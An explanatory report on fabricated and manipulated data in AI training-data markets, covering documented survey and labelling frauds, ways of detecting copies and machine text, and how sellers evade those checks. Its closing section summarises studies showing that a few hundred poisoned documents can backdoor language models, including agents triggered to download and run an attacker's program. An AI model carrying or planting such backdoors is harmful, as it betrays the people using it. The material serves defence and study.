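# Defending data markets against manipulated or fabricated training data

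## How training data is bought and sold, and where it can be falsified

Developers train a machine-learning model by feeding it example records, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until the two outputs match closely enough. A model trained on bad records will usually behave badly. Developers took most of their early training text from the public internet, but they now also pay suppliers for data, which gives sellers a reason to cheat. A seller can invent records, sell copies as originals, or plant records that make the buyer's model fail. Researchers working to defend data markets look for ways to detect such data before or after purchase, and for terms of sale that make cheating unprofitable.

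### The parties

*A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) defines a data market as any mechanism through which buyers and sellers exchange data products, directly or through an agent. A data product can be a dataset or something derived from one, such as a trained model. The definition covers an online catalogue as well as a private contract between a newspaper and an AI company.

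Zhang and colleagues distinguish several roles, though one party may hold more than one. The data owner holds the rights to the data, the seller sells it, and the buyer pays for it. A trade may also involve a broker, who acts as a buyer when dealing with the seller and as a seller when dealing with the buyer. A marketplace is the platform where these parties meet, such as Amazon's AWS Data Exchange.

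A data sale can first go wrong when the seller doesn't own the data. Nick Heiner, who works on training environments at the data company Surge AI, told Business Insider that a group had offered him a large company's codebase for millions of dollars. He concluded that the group had no right to sell it, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. The people who made the records are often left out of the deal too. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) documents 24 major AI data deals, only seven of which paid the original creators. In the other 17, the money stopped at intermediaries, so the people best able to tell whether a record is genuine had no part in the sale.

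### Finished datasets, made-to-order data and model updates

Some datasets are complete before a buyer seeks them, such as those that publishers and platforms license. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit's with Google, worth $60 million a year. Most of these licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can license the same text to other buyers.

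In 2026 much of the new demand is for companies' internal records. Developers want to build agents, models that carry out office work over many steps, and the public internet has few examples of such work. When Spirit Airlines went bankrupt, Google agreed to pay $10 million for about 100 million of its emails and 500 million chat messages, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the losing bid, from the data company Mercor, at $7.5 million. By November the sale was on hold, after a rival, micro1, made a higher offer and the flight attendants' union objected in court to the sale of its members' private information, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026), which draws on a Wired investigation. Healthy companies also sell their records, with micro1 acting as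 a broker. Micro1 says it pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the data of one mid-sized company, and it plans to spend $1 billion within a year on records to resell to AI developers, Inc. Russia reported.

Some training data is made to order. Mercor, for example, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to write material for AI developers and grade their models' answers. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills. A dishonest contractor can easily have a chatbot do the work and bill for it as expert work.

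The third product is a model update. Some data owners, such as hospitals, cannot let their records leave their premises. Instead, they train a copy of the buyer's model on those records and sell the resulting parameter changes. *Marketplace for AI Models* (Kumar, Finley and colleagues, 2020) sketches a marketplace for such updates. The buyer never sees the records, which protects patients but makes the seller's claims harder to check.

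Nobody knows how large the whole trade is. Gartner (2026), the market research firm, put worldwide spending on "AI data" at $826 million in 2025 and forecast $3.1 billion for 2026 and $6.5 billion for 2027. Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, told Wired that buyers already pay $40 billion to $50 billion a year, but Wired could not verify this figure, and Micro1 sells data. Gartner's 2026 forecast looks low, because Mercor alone was billing at a rate of $2 billion a year by that summer, nearly two thirds of the forecast. Gartner's category probably leaves out much of the made-to-order work. Most sales are private, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, so there is no list of them to check either number against.

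The market appears to be growing. Protege, a broker that prepares organisations' data for sale to AI developers, handled at least $100 million of deals in the first part of 2026. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) puts the figure for the same period a year earlier at about $30 million, though DonanımHaber's *İnternette veri tükendi, yapay zekâ e-postalara yöneldi* gives $30 million as the total for the previous year.

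A few AI developers account for most of the known purchases of training data. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document reported by The Information (cited in 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic told Wired that a large data market exists but that it does not buy the workflows of active companies like Wired.

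### The inspection problem

A prospective buyer who has examined a dataset has a copy of it and little reason left to pay, a problem Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. Sellers respond by holding the data back until the contract is signed. Until then, according to Zhang and colleagues, they show a description, the schema (the names and types of the fields) and the price, and buyers have to take the seller's word for all of it.

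Copying makes the problem worse because it leaves the original in place, so a dataset's owner may never learn that a second seller is offering it. Zhang and colleagues list near-free replication among the properties that set data apart from land, labour and capital.

A dataset's worth depends on the task and on what data the buyer already holds, so buyers usually learn it only after paying, when they train a model and test it. By then the records are mixed with those of other suppliers, and a disappointing result does not show which supplier's data was responsible. Even honest sellers have trouble proving that their data is valuable. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

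Privacy rules also prevent buyers from using the obvious test of whether a record is real, which is to contact the person it describes. In the Spirit sale, the seller was to strip the data of identities, and Google agreed not to try to restore them. That promise protects employees, but it would also stop a buyer from using this test to catch a forger.

Fabricated data can drive honest sellers out of a market because buyers cannot tell them from dishonest ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine record costs $6 to collect and is worth $10 to the buyer, while a fabricated one costs nothing and is worth nothing. If a fraction *h* of the records on offer is genuine and the buyer cannot tell which, an average record is worth 10*h* dollars, and the buyer will pay no more than that. Honest sellers need at least $6, so they stay only while *h* is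 at least 0.6. Once fabricated records exceed 40% of the supply, honest sellers leave and only worthless records remain.

### A hospital, ten clinics and four ways to cheat

Kumar and colleagues describe a new cancer hospital that wants a model to predict the early onset of a cancer. It has only a small set of records typical of its own patients and must get the rest from other institutions, whose patients differ. This section adds invented details to their case to show how training data can be falsified.

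The hospital holds 500 records of its own patients, each with a confirmed diagnosis. Its staff made these records and it believes they are clean, so they serve as its trusted reference set. Five hundred records are too few to train on, so the hospital buys 1,000 from each of ten clinics at $7 a record. Clinics 1 to 8 are genuine. One operator runs clinics 9 and 10 under different names, addresses and bank accounts, without the hospital's knowledge. At the costs above, each honest clinic makes a profit of $1,000. The operator makes up to $14,000 if it collects no genuine records.

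The operator's simplest option is to invent patients, either by writing the records by hand or by having a language model produce them. This is also the riskiest option. Zhang and colleagues describe a more cautious one, in which the seller mixes some falsified records into a genuine dataset to save on collection. US prosecutors have alleged that sellers of survey data invented data outright.

A clinic can also copy another clinic's records. Clinic 10 might sell clinic 9's records with every age shifted by a year and every visit by a few days. Each record looks plausible on its own because it is based on a real patient. The hospital then has records of only 9,000 patients when it believes it has bought 10,000. The 1,000 copied patients count twice in training, which biases the model towards whatever is peculiar to them.

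In a poisoning attack, the operator chooses or alters records so that a model trained on them behaves as the operator wants. In the crude version, the operator marks sick patients healthy and healthy ones sick, which lowers the model's accuracy. A subtler version creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The trigger is a rare code, which the operator puts in the scanner-type field of some records, marking all of those patients healthy whatever their scans show. The model learns that the code means "healthy" but still treats ordinary records normally. A test on the 500 reference records doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of them contains the code. When a later record does contain it, the model returns "no cancer".

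Finally, the operator can pose as several sellers, as it already does with clinics 9 and 10. Computer scientists call such false identities Sybils, and they are useful mainly in support of the other methods. Two clinics collect two payments and get around a limit on purchases from any one seller. If the hospital judges each clinic by how well its data agrees with the rest, clinics 9 and 10 can make each other look more reliable by agreeing. If the hospital expels one, the other can keep selling.

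### Cheating for money and cheating to do damage

Kumar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dishonest sellers of updates. Free-riders send random numbers in place of a trained update and hope to be paid, while adversaries poison the model to harm the marketplace's reputation. The same distinction applies to sellers of records, and a defence that works against one motive may be useless against the other.

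A seller that cheats for money is trying to save effort. It wants the hospital to be satisfied, or at least not to notice, so it will fake records only well enough to pass the checks. If passing the checks costs more than the $6 needed to collect a real record, the seller has no reason to fake one. The threat of withheld payment affects this kind of seller directly.

A saboteur might be a rival of the hospital, or someone who expects to gain when the model misses a cancer, so it can afford to lose the whole $14,000. It can also deliver 950 excellent records out of every 1,000 to help get the bad ones accepted. Its clinics may look better on average quality than some honest ones. Withholding payment does little to deter this seller, so the hospital has to find the harmful records or limit their effect on training.

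The method of falsification does not prove the motive. People who copy or invent data mostly want money, and people who poison it mostly want sabotage, but false identities are used for both, and someone who fabricates data to save effort can ruin a model without meaning to.

### Honest data that looks wrong

Bad records are common even in markets where nobody has set out to deceive. Zhang and colleagues cite an investigation of Facebook's advertising system and six data brokers that worked with it, which found that more than 40% of the attributes the brokers sold were inaccurate. This doesn't prove fraud, because a broker can guess people's incomes or interests badly in good faith.

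False data differs from noisy data in how the record came about. If a nurse mistypes a blood count, the record is noisy but not false, because a real patient was tested and the clinic has told the truth about where the record came from. A fabricated record may contain only plausible values, but it describes no real patient. Machine-generated data is not fabricated if the seller labels it as machine-generated, because the buyer knows what it is getting.

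Buyers of workplace data want some of its mess. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Wired that AI developers had been dissatisfied with experts simulating tasks because the simulations lacked the disorder of a real company. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* quotes Ansari making a similar point, that realistic tests of models need the noise of real workplaces. A dataset with no typing errors, abandoned threads or contradictions may deserve more suspicion than one full of them.

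Unusual data is harder to judge than noisy data. Suppose that clinic 3 serves a mining town, where patients are older than the hospital's and many have damaged lungs. Its records are accurate but differ from the reference set on almost every measure. They may be the most useful of the ten lots, since they cover patients missing from the hospital's own 500 records, or of little use, because the hospital never treats such patients. Either way, clinic 3 has earned its $7,000. A rule that rejects whatever looks unlike the reference set would reject clinic 3 and accept clinic 9, whose operator studied the hospital's published patient statistics and invented 1,000 patients to match.

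## Fabricated data: documented frauds and the checks that catch them

The fullest public record of invented data sold as genuine comes from market research. Two American companies, Op4G and Slice MR, sold fabricated survey answers for about ten years to clients that often checked what they bought. The scheme collapsed because of an employee rather than those checks.

### Op4G and Slice

Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", opened in New Hampshire in 2010. It acted as a broker between clients and its panel, a list of people willing to answer surveys. Clients hired it to survey particular kinds of people, and it paid panel members a small sum for their answers, which it passed on to the clients. Members were to share the payment with a charity, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*.

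Some clients wanted survey respondents who were hard to find, and in 2014 three senior managers, Frank Hayden, Frank Nappo and Daniel Harriman, decided to fabricate answers. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025) for Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive who joined them soon afterwards, describes the method. The conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same survey repeatedly, posing as a different person each time. They called these people "ants", gave each an ID number and paid them for every survey. The ants worked from the United States, Serbia, India and Brazil, and most of the conspirators worked as ants too.

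Clients commonly threw out surveys that were finished too quickly or that came repeatedly from one internet address. They also asked screener questions to exclude people outside the target group. The conspirators told the ants how long to spend on a survey and how to answer the screener questions, and told them to use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's real internet address.

In March 2020 Stoudt emailed the others about an order for 10,000 completed surveys of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took biologic drugs, with a payout of $6. The estimate on the order was five minutes per survey, but Stoudt had timed himself taking it and thought two or three was closer. He also told the others that it had no open-ended questions, which need a written answer. Finding 10,000 such patients would be a large job for an honest company. At three minutes a survey, 20 ants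 could fill the order in 25 hours each.

The conspirators sometimes mixed the ants' answers with genuine ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". The ants' work helped generate about 90% of the two companies' revenue over six years. Between 2014 and early 2025, the companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that included the ants' answers, but an unknown number of the answers in that work were real.

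Starting in 2018, the managers moved the operation to Slice, a new company based in Illinois. Op4G hired Kristen Tripphahn as chief operating officer in February 2022, and she later wrote that she discovered the scheme six months in. Retraction Watch credits her with exposing it, but the billing continued until early 2025.

*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, published in April 2025 by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, announced charges of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Hayden and Harriman pleaded guilty in February 2026 and Stoudt in early March, according to the office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market*. Each faces up to 20 years in prison, and Stoudt has accepted joint liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. The judge scheduled their sentencing for May and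 June, but in August Retraction Watch reported guilty pleas and no sentences. *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*, from the local radio station WZID, also reports Nappo's guilty plea and puts the number of victims at 64 or more, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities.

### What the buyers could do afterwards

David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, hired Op4G in 2020 for a study of mindfulness funded by the US National Institutes of Health. He was about to publish when he learned of the indictment. He called the FBI agent on the case, who told him that not all the data was fake but that nobody could tell how badly his own was affected. Victorson's team scrapped the data, collected it all again and repeated the analysis. He told Retraction Watch that the numbers changed slightly but the main findings held.

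That result has at least two possible explanations. Few of Victorson's original respondents may have been ants, or many may have been but answered much as genuine respondents would, so the averages barely moved. Either way, a buyer that looked only at the overall results would have had little reason to suspect fraud.

Other researchers could not separate the fabricated answers from the genuine ones, so they lost the genuine answers too. In June 2026 the *Journal of Adolescent and Young Adult Oncology* retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. Its authors could not show that any of their data was false, but they had lost confidence in their conclusions. A University of Chicago team had used Op4G to question 3,200 people for two studies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the university said it would make any appropriate corrections.

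Op4G and Slice sold market research, so Google's place on the list of victims does not mean that Op4G's answers went into a Google model. Google was the customer in a different case, which did involve AI training.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI hires people to write and label training data. Between March 2023 and April 2024 it ran a programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. The magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about it. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

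A former manager who approved contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody at Scale verified the degrees. The manager also said that there were too few people to track down spammers, and that Scale had once put 800 spammers into the manager's team. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid and that some of those Scale caught came back through a VPN.

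Scale's countermeasures were crude. Some of its memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This excludes honest workers in those countries, and dishonest ones can get around it with a VPN. Scale also advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

A Scale spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be true, because Scale may have paid a spammer for an entry and then discarded it. The documents are good evidence that a lot of spam entered the programme, but they don't show how much of it reached Google.

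### Verified accounts for sale

People sign up for this work through platforms such as Scale's Outlier. An applicant gives a name, address and phone number, uploads an identity document and supplies tax details. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada earns much more than one registered in India. Reporters for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch found that this difference supports a black market (*Scams and Shadow Workers*).

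In their first experiment, the reporters posed as a resident of Spain, "Bartolome", in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and use or sell it. Felix connected through a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through an ordinary home's internet connection and is harder to spot than a VPN. The reporters stopped after Outlier sent a confirmation code to Bartolome's phone and asked for his photo ID, so they don't know whether the account would have been approved. But the checks up to that point required only a real Spanish resident willing to help, and Felix said he obtained ten such accounts a day.

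The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid $70, then another $30, and the seller asked for $50 more without handing anything over. Some sellers evidently defraud buyers, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of accounts sold.

For their third experiment, they advertised for someone to work on a European account for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them. One, who said he already worked on a Canadian's account for half the pay, claimed Outlier suspends accounts mostly for poor work. Another, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. He couldn't work out why, but was sure the proxy was not the reason.

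Outlier would not tell AlgorithmWatch whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. It replied that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification, uses "real-time behavioral signals" and fraud detection, and investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. The team manager's complaint is some evidence that the monitoring works even when the identity check fails.

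A Kenyan mathematician using a rented account may solve the problems better than its Canadian owner would, but the buyer paid for a Canadian and got someone else. A person with 40 accounts can also sell the same effort 40 times under false identities.

### Finding copies

All of these sellers wanted to make money with less work, so a check would deter them only if passing it took about as much work as doing the job honestly. Op4G's clients checked how long respondents took, where their answers came from and what they claimed to be, all of which the ants could fake with almost no effort.

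As a seller mixes more real records with the fabricated ones, checks on the dataset as a whole get weaker, though checking each record individually still works as well as it would on a wholly invented dataset.

Searching for copies is one of the checks that can handle a mixture. To find exact copies, a program computes a hash of each record and looks for repeats. A hash is a short code that a fixed formula derives from the record's contents, and changing one character changes the code completely. In the example of the hospital and its ten clinics, clinic 10 sold clinic 9's records with every age shifted by a year, so this search would miss all 1,000.

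To find altered copies of text, the program can split each document into overlapping runs of five words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is *J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair is slow, because 10,000 documents form almost 50 million pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It hashes every run in a document and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals *J*. The program repeats this with 100 different hash functions, which gives each document a list of 100 numbers, and divides the list into 20 groups of five. It then compares in full only those pairs that match on every number in at least one group. The chance that a pair is compared in full is 1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰, which is 99.96% when *J* is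 0.8 and about 5% when *J* is 0.3.

A seller can easily evade this setting. Replacing every tenth word destroys half of the five-word runs, which lowers *J* to 1/3 and the chance of a full comparison to 8%. The buyer can raise that chance to more than 99% by using 50 groups of two numbers, but this also sends many more unrelated pairs for full comparison. If the seller has a chatbot paraphrase the document, hardly any runs survive, and the buyer has to compare meanings instead of words, which produces more false matches.

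Numerical records need a different comparison, in which the buyer should match on details that a copier is unlikely to think of changing. Clinic 10 moved each patient's visits by a few days. If it moved all of one patient's visits by the same amount, the intervals between them stayed the same. Two patients with the same ten intervals and the same blood results are almost certainly one patient.

A questionnaire with five yes-or-no questions has only 32 possible sets of answers, so 1,000 honest respondents will produce hundreds of duplicates. Searching for duplicates is therefore useless on surveys of that kind. It also finds only copies of material the buyer can search, so it will miss a clinic that copies from a hospital the buyer has never dealt with, or one that invents every patient from scratch.

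### Detecting machine-written text

A detector scores a passage and labels it machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written passages it labels machine-written, and its false negative rate is the share of machine-written passages it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both rates for three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, drawn from novels, news articles, blogs, résumés, and restaurant and product reviews. Then they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage. They also ran the counterparts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites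 machine-written text to escape detection.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, by model | Missed after rewriting by StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | Almost none of the longer texts, slightly more of the short ones |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | About 5% of longer texts, up to 21% of short ones |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | About half or more in most categories |
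| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | High throughout |

The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale. RoBERTa missed few machine-written passages only because it labelled nearly everything machine-written.

Short passages are harder to classify. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts in a category as AI-generated, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI gave no score for some of them. This matters for survey data, where a written answer is often a single sentence.

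Pangram's results are impressive, but a buyer should not expect to reproduce them exactly. No errors in 1,992 human passages is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also report that Pangram misses only about 1% of machine text when they cap its false positive rate at 0.01%, but a sample of 1,992 is too small to measure a rate that low, because a single error would be 0.05%. The human passages came from public collections, which the detectors' makers may have used in training. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular audits.

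A detector's flags are less reliable when less of the text is machine-written. Suppose a buyer checks 10,000 answers with a detector that misses 2% of machine text and wrongly flags 0.7% of human text, roughly GPTZero's performance on unaltered passages. If 1,000 of the answers are machine-written, the detector flags 980 of them and 63 human ones, so 6% of its flags are wrong. If only 100 are machine-written, it flags 98 of them and 69 human ones, so 41% of its flags are wrong. A buyer that refuses payment on a flag alone would then wrongly deny payment to dozens of honest workers.

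Jabarian and Imas suggest that detector users first decide what rate of false accusations they can tolerate, then set the threshold to stay below it. Pangram was the only one of the four detectors that kept false positives under 0.5% without missing many more machine-written passages. It was also cheap, averaging about two cents a passage.

Detectors score each passage separately, so they work on a mixture of human and machine-written text. But they only assess whether a passage was machine-written, so they would miss the ants, who were people. They also can't score a table of blood counts or the psoriasis survey, which had no written answers. And they may flag a worker who used a chatbot only to correct grammar, even though the content is genuine.

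### Typing records

A buyer who controls the page where people write can log each keystroke and paste. If 150 words arrive in one paste, they were written elsewhere.

Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, used typing records in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources* describes their experiment, which asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to summarise medical texts of about 400 words in at least 100 words. GPTZero recognised only six of ten machine-written summaries in their trial, so they trained their own detector for this task, with up to 99% accuracy. Combining it with the typing records, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46% of the summaries. The estimate covers one task on one platform, and that task was well suited to a chatbot. It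 is of historical interest as an early measurement, and GPTZero's later results show that detectors have since become much better at recognising text that nobody has tried to disguise.

Each answer has its own typing record, so this check too can pick out a pasted answer in a genuine batch. A cheat can retype a chatbot's answer instead, but 100 words take a few minutes. That may make cheating unprofitable on a low-paid task, though not on an expert's essay billed at hundreds of dollars. A program that controls the browser can produce keystrokes at any pace. The EPFL researchers also had ethical doubts about monitoring people's typing without telling them. A buyer of a finished dataset has only the typing records the seller supplies, which the seller can invent along with the text.

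### Attention and consistency checks

Survey researchers also put traps in the questionnaire. An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will answer correctly, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree". A consistency check asks for the same fact twice in different forms, such as age at the start and year of birth at the end. These traps catch people and simple scripts that click at random.

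Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found in a 2025 paper in the journal *PNAS* that AI chatbots could technically infiltrate online surveys. In 2026, the survey company Prolific studied whether they were doing so in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the study's design and results.

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his colleagues collected about 4,800 survey responses through 12 companies and 400 through Mechanical Turk, and ran them all through an "authenticity checker" built by Prolific. To test the checker, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent complete the survey 25 times each. It flagged all 125 AI responses and none of 124 human responses. In the main study, it flagged fewer than 1% of the responses from the 12 companies and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk.

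The responses the checker flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggested to Gordon that they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. To check this, his team gave the survey to three chatbots, which did better than human respondents on nearly every measure of quality. A buyer that ranks respondents by attention and consistency would therefore put a chatbot above most honest people.

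Westwood had declined to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that nobody can verify it, because Prolific has not let outside researchers use the checker. The objection is fair, since Prolific sells access to human respondents and paid for the study. The checker wrongly flagged none of the 124 people, but that is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2.4%. This is higher than the rate of flags at the 12 companies, so those flags could all be mistakes. The checker may also do worse against an agent built to evade it than against the standard products in the test. The team recruited only people with high approval ratings, so the result is weak evidence about respondents in general.

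Such doubts can't explain the contrast with Mechanical Turk, since 16% of 400 is about 64 responses. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data at the University of California, Davis, and was not involved in the study, called it rigorous. She and Gordon think dishonest humans are a bigger problem than chatbots. Gordon added that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

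Attention and consistency checks test each response separately, so they can filter random clicking out of a mixture that includes real answers. They do very little against ants, who are people who read the questions and can give perfectly consistent answers within a single survey. The inconsistency is between surveys, where one person has claimed to be hundreds of different patients. To detect it, the buyer needs something that links the surveys, such as a shared device, payment account or turn of phrase.

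### Going back to the respondents

The most direct check is to find the people behind the records and ask them. This works even when a dataset mixes real and fake records, and the buyer only needs to contact a random sample. If a tenth of the records are fake, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one in a hundred is fake, the buyer needs a sample of about 300 for similar odds.

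It is better to ask again for facts that a genuine respondent would easily remember, such as the year of diagnosis and the first drug prescribed, and compare the answers with the originals. An ant who has invented 500 medical histories is unlikely to remember which one goes with which name. Asking "Did you take this survey?" would not have caught the ants, because they had taken it many times.

Many honest people won't reply to a second request, so a missing reply doesn't prove that the data was fabricated. Often the buyer can't contact respondents at all, because privacy rules prevent it, as in the Spirit Airlines sale, or because only the seller knows who they are. A seller that runs the second round itself can send it to the same people it paid to pose as respondents, along with their old answers so that the two rounds match.

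When contact is impossible, the buyer can collect fresh data from another source, as Victorson's team did. This shows whether the buyer's conclusions were right, but not which records are fake. It also costs at least as much as the original purchase, so buyers won't do it routinely.

### Checks on the whole dataset

The simplest checks only verify a dataset's totals, and a wholly invented dataset can pass them. When JPMorgan Chase was negotiating to buy Frank, a start-up that helped students with financial aid, its founder Charlie Javice claimed 4.25 million users. She had a fake dataset made to match, according to the FDIC OIG, the inspector general's office of the US agency that insures bank deposits. An outside vendor accurately confirmed to the bank that the file had more than 4.25 million rows, but the count could not show whether those rows described real students. The bank paid $175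 million, and Javice was sentenced to 85 months in prison.

A stronger test compares the statistics of a dataset with those of a trusted reference set. Suppose that patients' ages in the hospital example have a standard deviation of ten years, and that the hospital compares the average age in a clinic's 1,000 records with the average in its own 500. By chance alone, the two averages will usually differ by no more than about 1.1 years. If the clinic has invented all of its patients, the hospital can detect the fraud once their average age is off by more than that. If the clinic has invented only 100 of the 1,000, the average age of those 100 has to be off by 11 years to shift the clinic's overall average as much, and even a careless forger would rarely make so large an error.

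The hospital could compare many more columns and the relations between them, since a forger who gets the ages right may forget that older patients usually have worse kidney function. This helps against wholly invented data, and against mixtures in which the fakes are numerous or clumsy. The hospital would still reject the honest mining-town clinic and accept clinic 9's inventions. Comparing sellers' data with each other to detect fraud has the same weaknesses, though some economists use such comparisons as a basis for pay.

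## Poisoned data: how little is needed and how buyers search for it

A seller that fakes records in bulk leaves a lot of evidence, but a saboteur may need to hide only a few hundred bad records among a million good ones. In the hospital example, the operator of clinics 9 and 10 planted a backdoor by marking patients healthy whenever a rare code appeared in the scanner field. Researchers used to assume that such an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large language model, that would be hundreds of millions of words or more, which few attackers could supply.

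### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, training each from scratch to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

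The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They chose a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

The team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, and the team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, with rises of more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

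Sellers usually supply made-to-order data for fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of example requests and answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

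Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Whether later training removes the poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive clean training. Their models were agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the trigger made them download and run a program the attacker chose. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained them further on clean data in three stages.

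Each model had 32 attempts at every prompt, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt ran the attacker's command. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor. At the largest size, poisoned models averaged 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%.

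In that experiment, 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also did a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger. The attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even though they used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger at this lower dose. An attacker probably needs more records when the behaviour is harder and when it has to survive more later training.

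*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a case in which later training on clean preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better, did deactivate a backdoor. The researchers had first fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% before the clean training.

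Hu and colleagues used the same kind of preference training, and it left their backdoor almost untouched, probably because the preference data covered a different subject. In both studies that data concerned harmful requests, as did the first backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor concerned computer commands. A buyer therefore can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor unless it happens to cover the same behaviour, and the buyer doesn't know what that behaviour is.

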